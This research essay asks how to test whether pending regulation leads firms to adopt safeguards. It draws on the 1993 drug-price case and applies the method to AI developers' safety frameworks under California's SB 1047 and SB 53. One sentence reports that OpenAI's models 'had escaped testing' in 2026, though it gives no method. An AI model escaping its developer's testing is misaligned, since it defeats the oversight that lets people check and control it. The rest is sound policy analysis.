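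The researcher also has to match each safeguard with the version of the bill that was pending when the developer adopted it. If a developer hired an outside evaluator in August 2025, a researcher who read only the final text of SB 53 could conclude that it did so without any legal pressure, although the version pending that month would have required it.

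## Comparing firms with more and less to lose from regulation

A bill that threatens the whole industry leaves no unaffected company for comparison, so researchers can't use timing alone to separate its effect from that of other events that affected every developer at once. But the bill would cost some companies more than others. In the forestalling inequality, a company with a larger loss from regulation, L, has more reason to pay for a safeguard. If fear of regulation is the cause, the companies with the most to lose should respond most, and there is no obvious reason for a summit or an incident to produce that pattern.

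The calculation works like the earlier one for safeguards that no bill required, except that it compares companies:

effect of the threat = change among more exposed firms − change among less exposed firms

The true effect is larger than this estimate if the less exposed developers were also responding to the bill.

### Drug makers in 1993

Ellison and Wolfram applied this logic to 23 makers of branded drugs during the debate over President Clinton's health plan, using two measures of exposure. One was the average number of years left on a company's patents, with more weight on its best-selling drugs. A company whose main patents were about to expire had little future profit to protect, so it had less reason to give up money now to avoid price controls later. The average across companies was 5.7 years, with a range from 0.4 years at Marion Merrell Dow to 20 at Amgen.

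The other measure was the share of a company's sales that came from types of drugs used mainly by elderly people. Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for the elderly, gave the government a ready way to control the prices of those drugs. The share averaged 36% and ranged from zero at four companies to 100% at Syntex. A company's exposure on one measure was almost uncorrelated with its exposure on the other.

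In 1990 Merck promised not to raise its prices faster than inflation. No other major drug maker joined it then, but by March 1993 eight more companies had made similar promises. On March 12 the industry's trade group, the Pharmaceutical Manufacturers Association, asked the Justice Department for an exemption from antitrust law so that its members could enforce a joint limit. The association cited the threatened regulation and said the limit was temporary and would end if the government adopted Clinton's plan. Few companies have been so open about acting to forestall regulation, although the association was also trying to persuade the government that the agreement was harmless.

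The department asked why companies that had already made individual promises needed a formal agreement. The association answered that an agreement would allow independent audits and a policy for dealing with companies that broke it. The department refused the request on October 1, 1993.

The companies seem to have coordinated anyway. Ellison and Wolfram examined the list prices of 106 top-selling drugs, counting each strength, form and package size separately. Between April and October 1993, while the department was considering the request, companies changed 162 of these prices, and 82 of the changes were increases of between 4.15% and 4.25%. No earlier half-year had more than one or two increases of 4.2%, and companies had tended to choose round numbers such as 5%.

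The choice of 4.2% is odd, because consumer price inflation hadn't been above 4.0% since July 1991. The only relevant figure that matches is the rise in drug producers' own prices during 1992, which the association's president had quoted in a speech that March. The companies may have promised to stay within inflation and then picked a more generous measure of it.

### Did the more exposed companies do more?

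The answer depends on which response and which measure of exposure we look at.

| Response | Companies with longer patent life | Companies with more sales to the elderly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Growth in political donations | Much more (correlation 0.80) | Less (correlation −0.38) |
| Promising to limit prices | No significant difference | Significantly more likely |
| Raising list prices by 4.2% | No significant difference | More likely, but significant only at the 10% level |
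| Similar changes in the prices buyers paid for antibiotics | Yes in 1993, but also in 1992 | Yes in 1993, but not in 1992 |

The correlation of 0.80 is the most striking result, but it depends heavily on two of the 20 companies with donation data. Amgen had by far the longest patent life and increased its donations by 396%. The figures in the paper give a correlation of 0.49 without Amgen, and 0.27 without both Amgen and Johnson & Johnson.

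Ellison and Wolfram suggest that companies may have used donations and promises as substitutes, with those holding long patents donating and those selling to the elderly making promises. They also acknowledge that their record of who promised may be inaccurate.

The evidence on the 4.2% increases is weaker than the paper's abstract implies. With both sales to the elderly and patent life in the model, the coefficient on sales to the elderly is 2.83 (standard error 1.65), with a 95% confidence interval of about −0.4 to 6.1. With sales to the elderly alone, the coefficient is 2.41 and isn't significant at the 10% level. Patent life made no detectable difference in either version.

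A check against 1992 is more persuasive. No single figure stood out that year, so the researchers counted all increases between 3.15% and 5.25% as if companies had coordinated on them. Companies with more sales to the elderly were significantly less likely to stay within that range. A permanent difference between companies should have appeared in both years, so the reversal suggests that something changed in 1993. The comparison is rough, though, because the range for 1992 is 21 times as wide as the one for 1993.

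### List prices and the prices buyers paid

The clustering at 4.2% was in list prices, which manufacturers report and anyone can look up. Hospitals, drugstores and other buyers negotiate discounts from those prices, and the public rarely learns what they pay. In a separate dataset of prices paid for antibiotics, Ellison and Wolfram found some clustering around the same period, but it was much less clear.

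They also checked whether the changes in prices paid had become more alike. The standard deviation of these changes was 5.76 percentage points in the six months to October 1993, the lowest of the ten half-years they studied. But it had already fallen from 8.22 to 5.82 in the previous half-year, so most of the narrowing came before the list prices clustered. The further drop to 5.76 could easily be due to chance.

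For the 15 antibiotics in both datasets, list prices rose an average of 1.54% every six months between 1990 and 1996, while the prices buyers paid rose 0.20%. A company could therefore keep its list price increases politically acceptable without giving up the same amount of revenue. The researchers conclude that the restraint reached buyers, but in a weaker form. They leave open whether the companies wanted only the appearance of restraint or found real coordination too difficult with so many products and customers.

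### Which AI developers are more exposed

The text of a bill is the most objective measure of an AI developer's exposure, because it defines which companies the bill would bind. The table uses the final texts in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) and AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). Both bills measure computing power by the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

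| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (enacted) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Computing power | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
| Money | Training cost above $100 million | Revenue above $500 million in the previous year, for the heaviest duties |
| Main duties above both thresholds | Safety protocol, shutdown capability, yearly outside audit | Published safety framework, summaries of risk assessments |
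| Duties above the computing threshold only | None | Basic report on each new model, incident reports |

#### Computing power

In 2024 the computing threshold mostly concerned models that didn't exist yet. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing power behind AI models, then put the frontier at 10^25 operations or more, and calculated that the largest models would pass 10^26 that year if growth continued at four times a year. A researcher could therefore measure exposure by how soon a developer would reach the threshold:

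years to threshold = ln(10^26 / operations in the largest model so far) / ln 4

A developer whose largest model used 5 × 10^25 operations would be covered in six months, one at 10^25 in about 1.7 years, and one at 10^24 in about 3.3 years. These times distinguish companies that a yes-or-no measure would group together. The calculation should use models from before the bill appeared, because a developer can avoid a threshold by training a slightly smaller model, whereas a drug maker couldn't quickly change the age of its patents.

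The definition can also change while a bill is pending. An analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee describes an earlier version of SB 1047 that covered models above 10^26 operations and models below that threshold that met an alternative test. A developer could have been covered in the spring and not in August without changing anything it did. Even a fixed threshold covers more companies over time, because computing gets cheaper. Epoch AI warns that regulators would have to cope with a large number of qualifying models or keep raising the threshold.

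#### Revenue and location

SB 53 counts affiliates' revenue, so Google DeepMind's total includes Alphabet's revenue and xAI's includes SpaceX's. A research unit with almost no sales of its own can therefore face the law's heaviest duties.

A company's share of business in the regulated state or region is the closest equivalent to a drug maker's sales to the elderly. This measure works poorly for SB 53, whose thresholds don't depend on sales in California. The share would matter if a developer were considering leaving the state, but leaving has become less practical. New York and Illinois now have frontier laws too, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

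Comparing regions of the world is more promising, but location alone gives the wrong prediction in the most obvious case. The French developer Mistral should be among the most exposed to European rules, yet it had no published safety framework and came last of nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a set of grades from a panel of outside experts. One company can't refute the explanation, and Mistral may have thought its models posed less risk than its American competitors' did.

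#### Open weights

Some developers release their models' weights, so anyone can download and modify them. SB 1047 would have made a developer test whether copies of its model could cause catastrophic harm, and take reasonable care to prevent it. These duties extended to copies that other people had fine-tuned, or trained further, up to a limit of 3 × 10^25 operations. A company can monitor how customers use a model and withdraw it if it keeps the weights private, but not once it has released them. But the bill required developers to be able to shut down only the models they controlled, as the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee pointed out.

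Meta was probably more exposed to SB 1047 than OpenAI or Anthropic because it had released the weights of its main models. It lobbied against the bill, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Policy Engagement on AI Safety Regulations* (2025). But it published its Frontier AI Framework only in February 2025, four months after the veto, while OpenAI and Anthropic had published theirs before the bill existed. If the threat of SB 1047 had been the main reason for publishing frameworks, Meta would probably have published its framework sooner. It may have lobbied instead of adopting a safeguard, much as some drug makers may have donated instead of making promises.

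#### Why a company's position isn't a measure of exposure

A company's opposition to a bill can change when its exposure doesn't, so opposition is not a reliable measure of exposure, although it is easier to identify. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI opposed SB 53, then asked California to strengthen it in August 2026, after the company's own models had escaped testing. The law's thresholds were the same both times.

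Anthropic, which had endorsed SB 53, was the first major company to publish a plan for complying with it. It published the plan on December 19, 2025, 13 days before the law took effect (Wu (2025), in *Anthropic’s Plan to Comply With State AI Law*). The other large developers faced the same duties and deadline, so the law's thresholds don't explain why Anthropic was first.

### A comparison using SB 53

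SB 53 had little room to increase the share of companies above its thresholds that publish a safety framework, which limits the most obvious test of its effect. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) already counted 12 companies with frameworks in March 2025. SB 53 became a transparency bill for the largest developers only on July 9, according to Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. It became law on September 29, and the count was still 12 in December.

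The contents of the frameworks are more useful. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but not to say when they would halt development. METR's December edition records which of the 12 frameworks contain each element. Companies don't reliably disclose their computing power, so any grouping involves guesswork. The narrow grouping below assumes that the law's heaviest duties apply to Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and the broad grouping adds Microsoft and Amazon.

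| Group | Sets capability thresholds (SB 53 topic) | States when it would halt development (not an SB 53 topic) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Narrow version: five covered companies | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Narrow version: the other seven | 4 of 7 | 4 of 7 |
| Broad version: seven covered companies | 7 of 7 | 5 of 7 |
| Broad version: the other five | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

In the narrow version, covered companies are 43 percentage points more likely to have the element that SB 53 requires and 23 points more likely to have the one it doesn't. We might attribute the 20-point difference to the law. In the broad version, the same calculation gives 49 points.

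The statistical significance of the first column also depends on the grouping. Three of the 12 companies, Naver, Cohere and Nvidia, have frameworks without capability thresholds. If these three were distributed at random, the chance that none would be in the covered group would be 16% in the narrow version and 4.5% in the broad one. Reclassifying two companies is therefore enough to make the result significant at the usual 5% level.

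Even the broad version doesn't show that the law had an effect, because the gap may already have existed in March 2025. A researcher would need to compare each company's framework from before July 9 with its framework from after September 29. SB 53 lists ten topics that a framework must cover. If covered companies went from six topics to nine on average, and the others from five to six, the estimated effect would be (9 − 6) − (6 − 5), or two topics.

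The state Senate passed SB 53 on May 28, according to Plural Policy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), six weeks before Wiener turned the bill into a transparency requirement. A company that revised its framework in June was therefore not responding to the later text, unless it had heard about the amendments in advance.

### Few companies, and differences that go together

There are fewer than ten leading developers, and a law aimed at the frontier covers most of them. Suppose a bill would cover seven of eight developers, and the one it leaves out responds least. That would happen by chance one time in eight, so even a perfect match between exposure and response would be weak evidence. If the bill covered four of the eight, and all four responded more than the rest, the probability of that happening by chance would be one in 70. A measure of exposure that split the leading developers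 more evenly would therefore have more statistical power. Reliance on open weights could in principle provide such a split, but among the large American developers it mostly separates Meta from the others.

A researcher could add smaller companies to the comparison, but they differ from the leaders in much more than their exposure to regulation. Companies above a computing threshold tend to have more capable models, more safety staff and more large customers, all of which are reasons to adopt safeguards even without a law. METR notes that the frameworks of Nvidia and Cohere emphasise risks in particular fields instead of focusing only on catastrophes. Cohere's framework has no capability thresholds, but this may be because the company doesn't expect its models to become dangerous enough to need them, rather than because SB 53 doesn't cover it.

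A period when no serious bill is pending can help to separate these causes, as 1992 did for the drug makers. If the largest developers still adopt more safeguards than smaller ones during such a period, size or capability is probably the reason. The best candidate is the months between the veto of SB 1047 and the expansion of SB 53, but several developers prepared frameworks for the Paris summit, which took place in those months.

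The companies that a law covers may also have little to lose from it. California's legislature wrote into SB 53 that the major developers had already adopted frameworks voluntarily, and the Assembly committee had earlier argued that SB 1047's risk assessments resembled what developers already claimed to do. CSIS's finding that successful state bills mirror industry practice suggests that this is common. A better measure would subtract what a company already does:

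exposure = cost of full compliance − cost of the required work the company already does

Suppose full compliance costs $40 million. A developer that already does $36 million of the required work has an exposure of $4 million, while a competitor that does only $5 million of it has an exposure of $35 million. Measured by the thresholds alone, the two would be equally exposed. But existing safeguards may be a response to earlier threats, so the researcher has to measure them before the bill appears.

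Changes to SB 53 could provide a cleaner test. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) treats which companies to cover as a choice California still has to make, and a state agency must recommend any updates to the law's definitions by January 1, 2027. If the legislature lowered the revenue threshold from $500 million to $250 million, for example, researchers could compare the newly covered companies with those already covered and those still below the threshold.

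### Visible safeguards and costly ones

Like a drug's list price, a published framework is visible to legislators and journalists, but it doesn't show how much testing a company does or whether the results ever delay a release. Frameworks are also fairly easy to revise. METR's *Published company policies* lists four versions of Anthropic's policy between February and May 2026.

The panel behind the Future of Life Institute's index found that by mid-2026, AI developers were expanding their visible safeguards while weakening costly ones. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached. Over roughly the same period, all but xAI weakened or dropped promises to pause development unilaterally. Pausing would cost a developer far more than publishing a longer document. Legal deadlines can explain the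 longer frameworks, and competition between the companies may explain the weaker promises.

Companies' reports about their own practice aren't a good substitute for observing it. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) counted xAI's framework as substantially implemented on the basis of xAI's own survey answers. The following summer, the institute's panel gave xAI a failing grade and found no evidence of a meaningful safety team, and no procedure linking a crossed danger threshold to a release decision. The company may have got worse in between, but its survey answers may also have been too generous.

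A framework still shows what a company was willing to commit to publicly on a particular date. Since January 2026, SB 53 has required large developers to follow their frameworks, barred them from making materially false statements about doing so, and required them to publish their reasons for any material change within 30 days. A framework from 2026 is therefore better evidence of practice than one from 2023, and a researcher who treats the two the same way will overstate what companies were doing in 2023.

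Evidence of what a company does in practice would include the dates of its safety tests, the computing power it used for them, its contracts with outside evaluators, and the releases it delayed. Some of these have a measurable cost, as OpenAI's monitoring of Astra does.

SB 53 will produce more of this evidence, but not all of it will be public. With each new model, a large developer has to publish summaries of its risk assessments and of how much outside evaluators took part. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from its internal use of models, normally every three months. Those internal-use summaries are exempt from public records requests, and the office's annual reports on safety incidents, due from January 2027, will be anonymous and combined across companies. To tell whether the more exposed companies did more, researchers would therefore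 need confidential access to each company's records.

With that access, they could run the same comparison on both the developers' published documents and their safety practices. Suppose that while a bill is pending, the more exposed developers' frameworks grow from 20 pages to 35, but the share of computing power they use for safety testing stays at 2%. Suppose also that neither figure changes at the less exposed developers. The bill would then appear to have led the more exposed developers to publish longer frameworks but not to do more testing.
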